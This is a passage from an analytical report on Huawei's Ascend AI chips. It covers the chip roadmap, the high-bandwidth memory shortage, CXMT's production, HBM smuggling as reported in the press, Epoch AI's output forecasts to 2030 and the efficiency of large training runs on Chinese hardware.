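By this measure the 950 is a step backwards from the 910C. Huawei cut the logic in each package from about 1,330 mm² to 800 mm², and a better design offset only a small part of the loss. But the 950 can work directly with 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, which the 910C cannot, so a model that runs well at low precision may run faster on the newer chip.

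Chinese chips have not caught up in memory bandwidth. Nvidia's Rubin reaches 22 terabytes per second, more than five times as much as the 950DT. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman found that Chinese memory bandwidth had been growing by 24% a year, compared with 13% elsewhere, and thought it might draw level in the next generation. They also found that the gap in 16-bit speed between the best Western and Chinese chips had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold.

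Price used to make up for some of this. The 910B sold for about $16,000 when the H100 cost $44,000, and it delivered roughly as many 16-bit operations per dollar. For the 950DT, Epoch AI had no authoritative price and assumed $20,000. Reports in September 2026 put it at about $37,300, which changes the comparison considerably:

| Chip and price | 4-bit speed per dollar (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth per dollar (gigabytes per second) |
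|---|---|---|
| B300 at $40,000 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Ascend 950DT at $20,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Ascend 950DT at $37,300 | 0.054 | 0.11 |

At the reported price, the B300's advantage in arithmetic per dollar grows from 3.4 times to 6.3 times. It also offers almost twice the bandwidth per dollar, where the two chips were level at the assumed price. Chinese companies cannot legally import a B300 at $40,000, so the comparison is useful as a rough estimate of what the export controls cost them, not as a guide to which chip to buy. The high price probably reflects scarcity more than manufacturing cost, and it could fall if supply improves. Despite the price, DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, The Straits Times reports.

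### The roadmap after September 2026

In September 2025, Huawei announced plans to release the Ascend 960 in the last quarter of 2027 and the 970 a year later, according to Fortune (2025). AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 the company split the 960 into two chips and brought both forward, the first of them by three quarters. The DT versions are for training models and generating answers, and the PR versions are for processing prompts and for recommendation systems. The specifications below come from a Russian trade site, ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

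| Chip | Planned launch | 8-bit speed (PFLOP per second) | 4-bit speed (PFLOP per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | first quarter of 2027 | 2.0 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 2.0 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 38.4 |

The 960PR's 4-bit speed is double what observers had expected, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. Its 8-bit speed matches the 960DT's, so the improvement helps only work that tolerates very low precision, mainly running models rather than training them.

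Before this announcement, Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's lead in 4-bit speed per chip would grow to about 17.5 times in 2027, based on a comparison of Rubin, at about 35 PFLOP per second, with the Ascend 950. If Huawei keeps to its new dates, the 960DT will reduce the ratio to about 9 early that year and the 960PR to between 4 and 5 in the autumn. Huawei would still be years behind, since the 970 should roughly match the 4-bit speed of the B300, which Nvidia launched three years earlier.

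Huawei's record gives some reason to trust its launch dates. The 950PR entered mass production in the first quarter of 2026, as planned, with the speeds that Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* had listed the year before. But Huawei can meet a launch date without shipping many chips, and full-scale shipments of the 950PR were not due until the second half of the year.

A better manufacturing process cannot account for the planned gains either. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on N+3, the same process as the 950, and the 970 to move only to N+4. Most of the improvement must come from larger dies or more dies per package. Suppose SMIC wants 1,600 mm² of working logic, twice the amount in a 950. At the illustrative defect density, it would have to process about 4,500 mm² of silicon if it made four 400 mm² dies, but about 12,800 mm² if it made two 800 mm² dies. Huawei therefore has good reason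 to add small dies, although each one makes the package harder to assemble and a failure more expensive.

Larger packages also increase the performance of a single chip much more than they increase China's total computing power. If a chip is twice as fast because it contains twice as much silicon, a factory can make only half as many from the same wafers. Users benefit from having fewer chips to connect, but the country's total supply grows only with more wafers, better yields, denser processes, better designs and more memory.

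### Stacking logic dies

Huawei hopes to get around the limits of SMIC's process from 2030 by stacking logic dies. Its technique, LogicFolding, splits a circuit across two or more dies bonded on top of each other. This fits more transistors into each square millimetre of the package without shrinking them. Signals can also travel a short vertical distance instead of along a long wire across the die, which saves power and lets the chip run faster.

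Huawei also hopes to make it easier to keep large logic dies supplied with data from memory. Data normally enter a die at its edges, and doubling a die's length and width quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the total edge length. Memory bonded directly above or below the logic could connect across the whole surface.

The first product to use folding is a phone processor, the 2026 Kirin. Huawei reports that partial folding raised its transistor density by 54%, to 238 million per square millimetre, cut power use by 41% and raised the peak clock speed by 13%. The company plans to reach 292 million by 2030 and 400 million in 2031, and equates the latter with a 1.4 nm process. Two full layers could provide only about 310 million, so reaching 400 million probably requires a third layer or a denser circuit layout. The first Ascend chip to use folding, the 990, is due in 2030.

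AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. If a factory bonds two whole wafers together, it cannot avoid pairing some good dies with bad ones. A stack works only if both of its dies do, so it has the same yield as a single die of twice the area:

*Y* = e^(−2*DA*)

At the illustrative defect density, 49% of stacked Kirin dies would work, compared with 12% of stacked 400 mm² dies and under 2% of stacked 800 mm² dies. Bonding faults would lower these figures. The factory could test the dies first and bond only good ones, but would then have to place each one individually. Heat is another obstacle, since a phone chip uses perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend uses hundreds.

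Nvidia should stack logic before Huawei does. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman chips to do so in 2028, using TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. That would give them over 500 million transistors per square millimetre, nearly four times the density of an unstacked Huawei Ascend chip on SMIC's N+4 process.

LogicFolding does suit a country under export controls. Chinese firms have decades of experience in packaging, and the memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers this way for its storage chips. US controls cover some of the equipment for making vertical connections through the silicon, but not the main bonding machines. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that makes them, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter, though the figures do not show what the buyers wanted the machines for. Washington and its allies could still restrict these machines before the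 Ascend line depends on them. They may have little time to do so, because the Chinese equipment maker Naura unveiled its own bonding machine in March 2026.

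## High-bandwidth memory and the volume of Chinese chip output

Stacked logic may give Huawei stronger chips after 2030, but for now memory limits how many chips it can finish. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that Chinese factories could make enough logic dies for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, but only enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for about 300,000. Huawei has since eased the shortage by putting slower memory in about half of its chips and using foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, with less than 4% of the combined computing power of Nvidia's output that year.

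### Why memory runs out before logic

A 910C has 128 GB of memory. Huawei has mostly used 16 GB stacks, so each chip needs eight:

2,000,000 stacks ÷ 8 = 250,000 chips

Patel and colleagues expected ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) to make roughly 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. CXMT is China's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, from which HBM stacks are made. A failed package wastes its memory, so if a fifth of packages fail, as Epoch AI assumes for the 910C, each finished chip uses an average of ten stacks rather than eight, and 2 million stacks make only 200,000 chips.

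China has plenty of ordinary DRAM. SemiAnalysis, Patel's research firm, says the Chinese memory maker CXMT was founded in 2016. By the second quarter of 2026, CXMT had 10% of global DRAM revenue. Patel and colleagues thought that less than half of its wafers would be enough to make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year. But CXMT had not yet installed the equipment to convert its production lines to HBM.

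HBM also uses up wafers quickly. According to Tom's Hardware, an HBM3 die is three or four times as large as an ordinary DRAM die. Many stacks then fail. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) puts CXMT's yield for HBM3E, an improved version of HBM3, at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. If the layers of a stack fail independently, its yield is

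*Y* = *p*^*n*

where *n* is the number of layers and *p* the chance that each one works and bonds properly. For a stack of eight layers, a yield of 25% means that *p* is about 84%, and a yield of 70% means that it is about 96%. CXMT could therefore almost triple its output from the same wafers with a fairly modest improvement in each layer.

CXMT also gives up profitable sales of ordinary memory when it switches wafers to HBM. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) cites an estimate that DRAM contract prices rose by around 60% in a quarter. A wafer of ordinary memory yields several times as many dies as a wafer of HBM and avoids the losses from stacking.

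Export controls on HBM equipment slow CXMT but do not stop it. Patel and colleagues report that the company stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and could still buy machines from Japan that make the vertical connections through each die. It could not buy the best bonding machines, but older ones can do the job, though more slowly. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu were also adding stacking capacity.

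The Chinese government seems to agree that memory is the bottleneck. In the 2025 trade talks, it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM. According to Patel and colleagues, it did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

### The stockpile of foreign memory

Most of the HBM in Huawei's chips so far came from Samsung, which had struggled to sell it to Western AI chipmakers and found customers in China instead. The US government announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of that month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. At eight stacks per chip, that would be enough for 875,000 910Cs, more than the 805,000 Ascends of all types that they expected Huawei to make in 2025. They estimate the whole stockpile at about 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from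 Samsung.

Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million and calculates how much memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026. The table converts this calculation to stacks and allows for the loss of a fifth of packages.

| Step | Stacks (millions) |
|---|---|
| Foreign stacks in China before the controls | 13.0 |
| Huawei's share, assumed to be 80% | 10.4 |
| Used for about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs (four stacks each) | −1.5 |
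| Used for about 610,000 Ascend 910Cs (eight stacks each) | −6.1 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

The remainder is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. This figure is a small difference between two large numbers, so it depends heavily on the assumption that Huawei received 80% of the stockpile. With 70%, Huawei could make only 150,000 more chips, and with 90%, it could make 410,000.

Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI assumes Huawei will use up the last of it during 2026. On either estimate, from 2027 Huawei will have to rely on Chinese and smuggled HBM or make more chips without HBM.

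### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by adding up the number of chips each source of memory could support. The last column multiplies Epoch's chip counts by the H100-equivalents per chip given earlier, 0.76 for the 910C and 0.505 for the 950.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
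| Ascend 910C | Stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 326,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 867,000 |

Epoch AI's own total for Huawei is slightly higher, at 880,000 H100e. It expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but only 3.8% as much compute, and that figure is no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Huawei's total is still more than seven times the 120,000 H100s that could reach the compute threshold of the loosest proposed training ban in 100 days.

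Only 14% of this compute comes from chips with Chinese HBM. Another 42% depends on foreign HBM, most of it from a stockpile that Huawei cannot replace.

The figure for the 950PR, the largest item, is based on Huawei's reported production plan. Epoch AI infers that the chip does not use HBM partly because a purported image shows its memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but that figure is also a company plan, so it does little to confirm how many chips Huawei has made.

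Estimates of Chinese HBM output in 2026 depend heavily on timing. Epoch AI uses an estimate from Patel's firm that CXMT would increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Wafers started after July therefore count towards 2027. These two assumptions reduce the 2026 estimate by a factor of four.

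Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and fits the 950DT with 96 GB instead of the full 144 GB. The smaller version would suit CXMT, which is more likely to manage eight-layer stacks than twelve-layer ones. If Huawei put 144 GB in every 950DT, the same Chinese and smuggled memory would be enough for about 213,000 chips instead of 320,000.

The smuggling figures are the weakest, and Epoch AI calls them highly speculative. It looked at the published monthly revenues of CoAsia and Faraday, two Samsung distributors that allegedly sold restricted HBM to China. It counted revenue above the usual level as smuggling, converted it to memory at $15 per gigabyte and assumed 80% of it went to Huawei. Some of the extra revenue could have come from other business, and the method misses smuggling through other companies. Doubling the assumed price to $30 per gigabyte would halve the estimate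 from 80,000 chips to 40,000.

An error there would barely change the 2026 total, since those chips provide less than 5% of the compute. Delays to the 950DT would change it more. 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), a Chinese investor site's summary of analysts' notes, reports that limited capacity will keep Huawei from shipping the chip in volume until the end of 2026 or early 2027. If no 950DTs arrived before 2027, Huawei's 2026 output would fall to about 1.2 million chips and 705,000 H100e, or 3% of Nvidia's. Any HBM intended for them could still be used in chips in 2027.

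### How the 2025 forecast compares

Patel and colleagues expected that, without further smuggling, Ascend production would fall to 250,000 or 300,000 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI instead estimates that production will nearly double.

The two estimates are nevertheless close on Chinese HBM. Two million 16 GB stacks hold 32 million GB. Epoch AI's 240,000 chips contain 23 million GB, and making them would use 29 million GB if a fifth of packages failed. Both estimates use wafer figures from the same firm, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They differ mainly because the later estimate includes a larger remaining stockpile, some smuggled memory and, above all, 750,000 chips that do not need HBM.

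Patel and colleagues had dismissed that last option because they thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading language models, both for modern reinforcement learning and for serving many users. Huawei dealt with this by putting slower memory in the 950PR, which processes prompts, and saving its HBM for the 950DT. It could raise its H100e total by making more 950PRs, but it would lack chips that generate answers quickly.

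The 2025 forecast also gives a rough idea of how much the memory shortage limits Huawei's output. Five million 910Cs would equal 3.8 million H100e, about four times Huawei's estimated output this year but only 17% of Nvidia's. The rest of the gap with Nvidia comes from weaker chips and lower production of logic dies.

### How smugglers move HBM

Smuggled memory has become more important as the stockpile shrinks. The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* describes a method that exploits a gap in the 2024 rule. The United States bans exports of standalone HBM to China, but officials judge a finished package by its processor, not its memory.

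*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) recounts how one smuggler runs a company that designs processors too weak for data-centre use. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them, and the smuggler ships the packages to Hong Kong as ordinary processors. Couriers carry them into mainland China in luggage and car boots. Workshops there melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many memory stacks crack or warp in the process.

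Patel and colleagues described an earlier version of the scheme, in which CoAsia and Faraday allegedly supplied HBM attached to chips that did not work. They believed this supply had stopped after they exposed it, but thought other sources might remain.

A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one unit of HBM3E costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Huawei has reportedly told customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. The 960DT has 288 GB of memory, or eight stacks of 36 GB. At the broker's price, the memory alone would cost about $32,000, close to the $37,300 reported for a complete 950DT.

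These reports show that buyers are desperate, but they don't show that smuggling is large. The dealers were anonymous, and no data on shipment volumes or seizures is available to check their accounts. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. But a company planning a flagship product around smuggled memory presumably expects to get a lot of it.

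Smuggled HBM would also weaken a useful check in an AI agreement. Inspectors could divide a country's HBM supply by the amount in each chip to see whether the country had declared too few chips. The supply figures would not include smuggled stacks, and the calculation would also miss chips that don't use HBM, such as the 950PR.

### CXMT and Huawei's own memory at the end of 2026

CXMT has made progress but is behind schedule. It had planned to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had not yet placed orders for mass production. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* then reported that the company was making the more advanced HBM3E in small quantities.

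In late October, Reuters reported that CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. One source said the samples' performance in tests was closer to that of SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT's version will also probably cost more than foreign HBM3E. CXMT is going ahead despite low yields because its customers cannot get enough memory elsewhere. According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, mass production could follow in 2027. Samsung is already selling the next generation, HBM4.

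*The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of 25 November. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM therefore looks too high for 2026. At four stacks per chip, Huawei would have needed 960,000 working stacks, most of them well before December, to finish the chips in 2026.

Huawei's share of CXMT's output is also uncertain. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) names Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, as recipients of the October samples. Borecraft reported in May that Huawei had samples of CXMT's HBM3. If Huawei were confident of getting three quarters of the Chinese supply, it would have less reason to send its customers looking for Korean memory.

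Huawei uses what it describes as HBM of its own design, with a slower type called HiBL in the 950PR and a faster type called HiZQ in the 950DT. But it has not named the manufacturer, as Downing points out. The dies could come from a Chinese factory that has not announced its production, or from abroad. Someone would probably have to take a 950DT apart to find out.

Huawei is also working on a more ambitious design. *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026), from the Japanese technology site すまほん!!, describes a paper that the company will present at a chip conference in February 2027. The memory has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the HBM4 standard, so it could move twice as much data at the same speed per connection. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) likewise reports that the connections are twice as dense as those in the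 HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce.

Huawei would still need a supply of DRAM wafers, and the design may be hard to make. Huawei bonds five whole wafers together, which causes the same yield problem as in stacked logic. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, only 59% of the stacks would, even with perfect bonding. If 80% of the dies worked, only 33% of the stacks would. Memory makers can repair some faults with spare cells, which would help. The paper is good evidence of Huawei's design skill but does not change the outlook for 2027 much.

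### Forecasts to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will raise its HBM production to 55,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. It expects Huawei's share of that memory to fall to 65% as Cambricon, Alibaba and others make more chips. Under these assumptions, Huawei could produce about 1 million H100e in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

The forecast leaves out smuggled HBM and chips without HBM, so it starts from the 121,000 H100e with Chinese HBM in 2026, not the total of 880,000. Huawei's actual output in 2028 should be higher than 1 million unless it stops making chips like the 950PR. The table divides Nvidia's advantage into its larger supply of working HBM and its higher performance per gigabyte of HBM.

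| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

China closes most of the gap in memory supply by 2028, but the gap in compute only halves because Nvidia's chips improve faster. Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth, with its output rising from 1.4% of Nvidia's to 3.2%. Bandwidth may be the fairer comparison for running large models, which often depends more on bandwidth than on arithmetic.

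The 2028 ratio depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in each chip. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB for the Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's main chip that year, but reports have ranged from 192 GB to 1 TB. At 1 TB per chip, Nvidia could make only about a quarter as many chips from the same memory, and its advantage in compute would fall to roughly 25 times. Epoch AI finds a gap of more than 20 times even at the extremes of its confidence intervals.

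Smuggling would not close the gap. Epoch AI considers a deliberately implausible case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese makers in 2028. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and almost $300 billion at the price the Shenzhen broker quoted in November for a 36 GB stack, about $110 per gigabyte.

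Analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by 2030, and the share it devotes to HBM could rise from 9% to more than 30%. Together, these changes would mean about ten times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. XMC is also entering the business and has bought equipment for about 3,000 HBM wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output* reports that XMC's parent company, the storage-chip maker YMTC, plans to use half of a new plant for DRAM and to apply its packaging experience to HBM.

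In its optimistic case, Epoch AI assumes that China makes 2 million DRAM wafers a month at the end of 2030 and uses 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. Huawei's output would then be 12% to 18% of the estimate for Nvidia in 2028, but up to 20 times its own total output this year.

Epoch AI calls this a rough scenario. It uses a 4-bit speed of 16 PFLOP per second for the Ascend 980, but Huawei's newer roadmap puts it at 28. If the memory per chip stayed the same, the range would rise to between 21 and 32 million H100e. But the planned 8-bit speed of 7.2 PFLOP per second is slightly lower than the scenario implies, so an estimate based on 8-bit speed would fall a little.

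Logic dies could also become scarce again by then. The optimistic case implies 3 to 4.5 million Ascend 980s, each about seven times as fast as a 950 at 8 bits. If denser transistors added a fifth more speed and the rest came from extra silicon, each chip would need about twelve 400 mm² dies. At the yield used earlier for the 950, Huawei would need roughly 48,000 to 73,000 wafers a month, close to all of SMIC's forecast advanced capacity for 2027. SMIC should have more capacity and better yields by 2030, but Huawei could no longer count on a large surplus of logic dies.

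### Signs that the memory limit is lifting early

CXMT's yield is probably the most important number to watch. If it reached 50%, CXMT would get twice as much HBM from each wafer as it does now. Epoch AI's forecast already assumes some improvement by 2028, so it would be too low only if yields rose sooner or further than assumed.

CXMT might also devote more wafers to HBM than expected. Borecraft reports a plan to move about 60,000 wafers a month to HBM3, with mass production by the end of 2026. That is twice the figure in Epoch AI's model for the end of this year and slightly more than its figure for the end of 2027. CXMT has so far missed its HBM target dates, and at a 25% yield the extra wafers would produce little usable memory. But if it reached 60,000 wafers a month early in 2027, Chinese HBM supply would be most of a year ahead of the forecast. AI chips using that memory would follow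 about five months later, so outside observers would have some warning.

Prices would react faster. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their chip prices by 20% to 50% this year as memory became more expensive, according to Reuters. If those prices fell while shipments grew, and smuggled HBM3E became much cheaper than $4,000, the shortage would be easing. A fall in the smuggling price alone could mean either more Chinese HBM or more successful smuggling. Taking apart the first 960DTs in 2027 should help distinguish the two by showing whether their memory came from CXMT or South Korea.

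Washington could also lift the limit by agreeing to China's request for HBM. Patel and colleagues' comparison of logic and memory supply suggests that this would raise Ascend output faster than anything CXMT can do in the next year, because SMIC could already make the dies.

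## Training large models on Chinese chips

Estimates of Huawei's output in H100-equivalents count every chip at its rated speed. Chips never reach that speed in training, and Huawei's appear to fall further short of it than Nvidia's do. Chinese developers nevertheless reported several large training runs on domestic chips in 2026. Low efficiency makes such runs slower and more expensive but does not prevent them.

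*Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) separates three jobs that reports about such runs often blur. In pre-training, the most demanding, a model learns patterns from enormous amounts of data. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and takes less compute. Inference is running the finished model. Limits on training compute mainly concern pre-training, whereas Chinese companies use domestic chips mostly for inference. News that a model runs on Huawei chips is therefore weak evidence about how its developer trained it.

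### Why chips spend much of their time waiting

The usual measure of training efficiency is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' rated speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic:

*MFU* = 6 × *P* × *D* ÷ (*n* × *s* × *t*)

*P* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of one), *D* is the number of tokens, *n* is the number of chips, *s* is each chip's peak speed and *t* is the training time. Six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how the parameters should change.

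A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers split it among many, which then have to exchange data constantly. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, measures this overhead on Huawei hardware in unusual detail. The institute's engineers post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910Cs. With the publicly available recipe, the model's calculations used only 11.67% of the chips' theoretical peak computing power, a measure known as model FLOPs utilization (MFU). Communication took up 52.2% of the chips' active time. Nearly half of that communication time was spent combining partial results and sharing parameter updates, and more than a third was spent passing data from one group of layers to the next.

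Splitting a model by layers also leaves chips idle, because the later stages have nothing to do until the first data reach them, and the early stages finish first. With *p* stages and *m* batches of data, the idle share is

(*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1)

In an example from China Telecom's *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), four stages and eight batches waste 27% of the time.

The Shenzhen engineers had less trouble with the main arithmetic, as the chips' matrix units were busy about 95% of the time in the largest matrix multiplications. But V4 handles long texts by using only selected parts of them, and one program needed to train this feature took up 17% of computing time while barely using the arithmetic units. A single training step also launched more than 200,000 small programs, many of which only moved or converted data. The engineers rewrote slow programs, merged small ones and changed how they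 split the model, which raised the MFU to 34.22%. The chips stayed the same, so most of the original loss must have come from software and how the work was organised.

Nvidia's customers get much of this software ready-made with CUDA. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, appeared more than a decade later, and Blablová and Rahman report that developers often find it unstable and poorly documented. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to convert their CUDA code and keep it running. Conversion should be easier on the Ascend 950, which, according to Epoch AI, adds hardware support for the way CUDA programs organise their work.

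Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimate that Nvidia's GB300 can do eight to ten times as much training as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, although its rated speed in the same number format is only about five times as high. The share of its rated speed that the Ascend achieves in training would therefore be only 50% to 63% as large as the GB300's. If that held for all of Huawei's chips, the computing power it produces in 2026 would equal about 2% of Nvidia's for training, compared with just under 4% by rated speed. The ratio is modelled rather than measured, and the 2% figure may be too high because over 40% of Huawei's computing power in 2026 comes from the 950PR, which has slow memory.

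### CloudMatrix and the SuperPoD

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by putting more of them on its fastest network. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascends across 16 racks, and its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects 8,192. The last column of the table shows how much data the network would have to carry if half the chips sent data to the other half at full speed.

| System | Chips | Speed per chip (terabytes per second) | Availability | Capacity needed between halves (terabytes per second) |
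|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | shipping | 32 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 | second half of 2026 | 65 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | shipping | 77 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 | late 2026 | 4,096 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 1.1 | late 2027 | 8,518 |

Nvidia's racks and the CloudMatrix have this capacity, so any chip can send at full speed whatever the others are doing. The SuperPoD would need over 120 times as much of it as a Blackwell rack, which would take a huge number of switches and optical parts that use power and sometimes fail. Huawei instead builds the network in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, while data for a distant chip pass through several links that other traffic may also be using. The figure of 1 terabyte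 per second is only the rate at which a chip can feed data into the network. Huawei does not publish the speed between distant chips or between the network's two halves, so outsiders cannot judge how well the whole system would train one model.

Nvidia's network also slows down with distance. A Blackwell chip can send only 100 gigabytes a second beyond its own rack, a ninth of its speed inside the rack. But because Nvidia's chips are more powerful than Chinese ones, they can keep more of the heaviest communication inside one rack.

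A layered network does least harm to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many separate sub-networks, or experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Developers can spread the experts over many chips, and the messages between them are small. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), calculates that expert traffic in V4-Pro need not slow the chips down as long as they perform no more than 6,144 operations for every byte the network can carry. For an Ascend 950 at 8-bit speed, that means

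10^15 ÷ 6,144 ≈ 163 gigabytes per second

which is about a sixth of its rated connection. The calculation leaves out delays and congestion, but the Shenzhen measurements fit it: expert traffic made up only 14.5% of communication time.

Training slows most when many distant chips must exchange large amounts of data at every layer. Developers can avoid some of these exchanges by arranging the model to suit the network. China Telecom's engineers kept the frequent exchanges inside each of Huawei's high-speed systems and sent only combined parameter updates between systems. This also let them stop splitting the model by layers. In a test with 1,024 processors, the time for one training step fell from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds.

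### What developers have trained so far

Until recently, Chinese developers trained their AI models mostly on Western chips. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on them. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware, iFlytek's Spark 3.5, appeared in January 2024. Huawei has also trained models on its own Ascend chips, including Pangu Ultra, which used roughly 6,000 of them. It reported a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of about 30% for Pangu Ultra, meaning that training used about 30% of the chips' theoretical peak performance.

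DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent its own engineers, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The account is second-hand and does not include the number of chips or the cause of the failure.

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 in two versions, V4-Pro and the much smaller V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. According to Baptista at Reuters, Huawei said its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training but did not specify which part, and DeepSeek did not say whether it had used Nvidia chips. Firstpost reported that two months earlier, a senior US official had told Reuters that DeepSeek trained its latest model on Nvidia Blackwells in mainland China and might claim to have used Huawei's chips. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence for a related report of smuggled Blackwells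 and called such smuggling far-fetched, according to TechCentral.ie. Huawei, the US official and Nvidia all have an interest in the answer, and Quartz (2026) notes that the division of the work between Huawei and Nvidia chips is unknown.

In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that the Huawei chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training. They find the four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference but not for pre-training, and conclude that the transcript does not show where DeepSeek pre-trained V4.

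The Shenzhen work on V4-Pro does not settle this either, because the engineers started from DeepSeek's finished model. James (2026) reports in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that the city's government said the cluster had 1,000 chips, apparently referring to the same project.

**Meituan LongCat-2.0.** In June 2026 Meituan, a food-delivery and local-services company, said it had trained this model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses an average of only 48 billion for each token. Meituan reported training it on over 35 trillion tokens, so the run took about

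6 × (48 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

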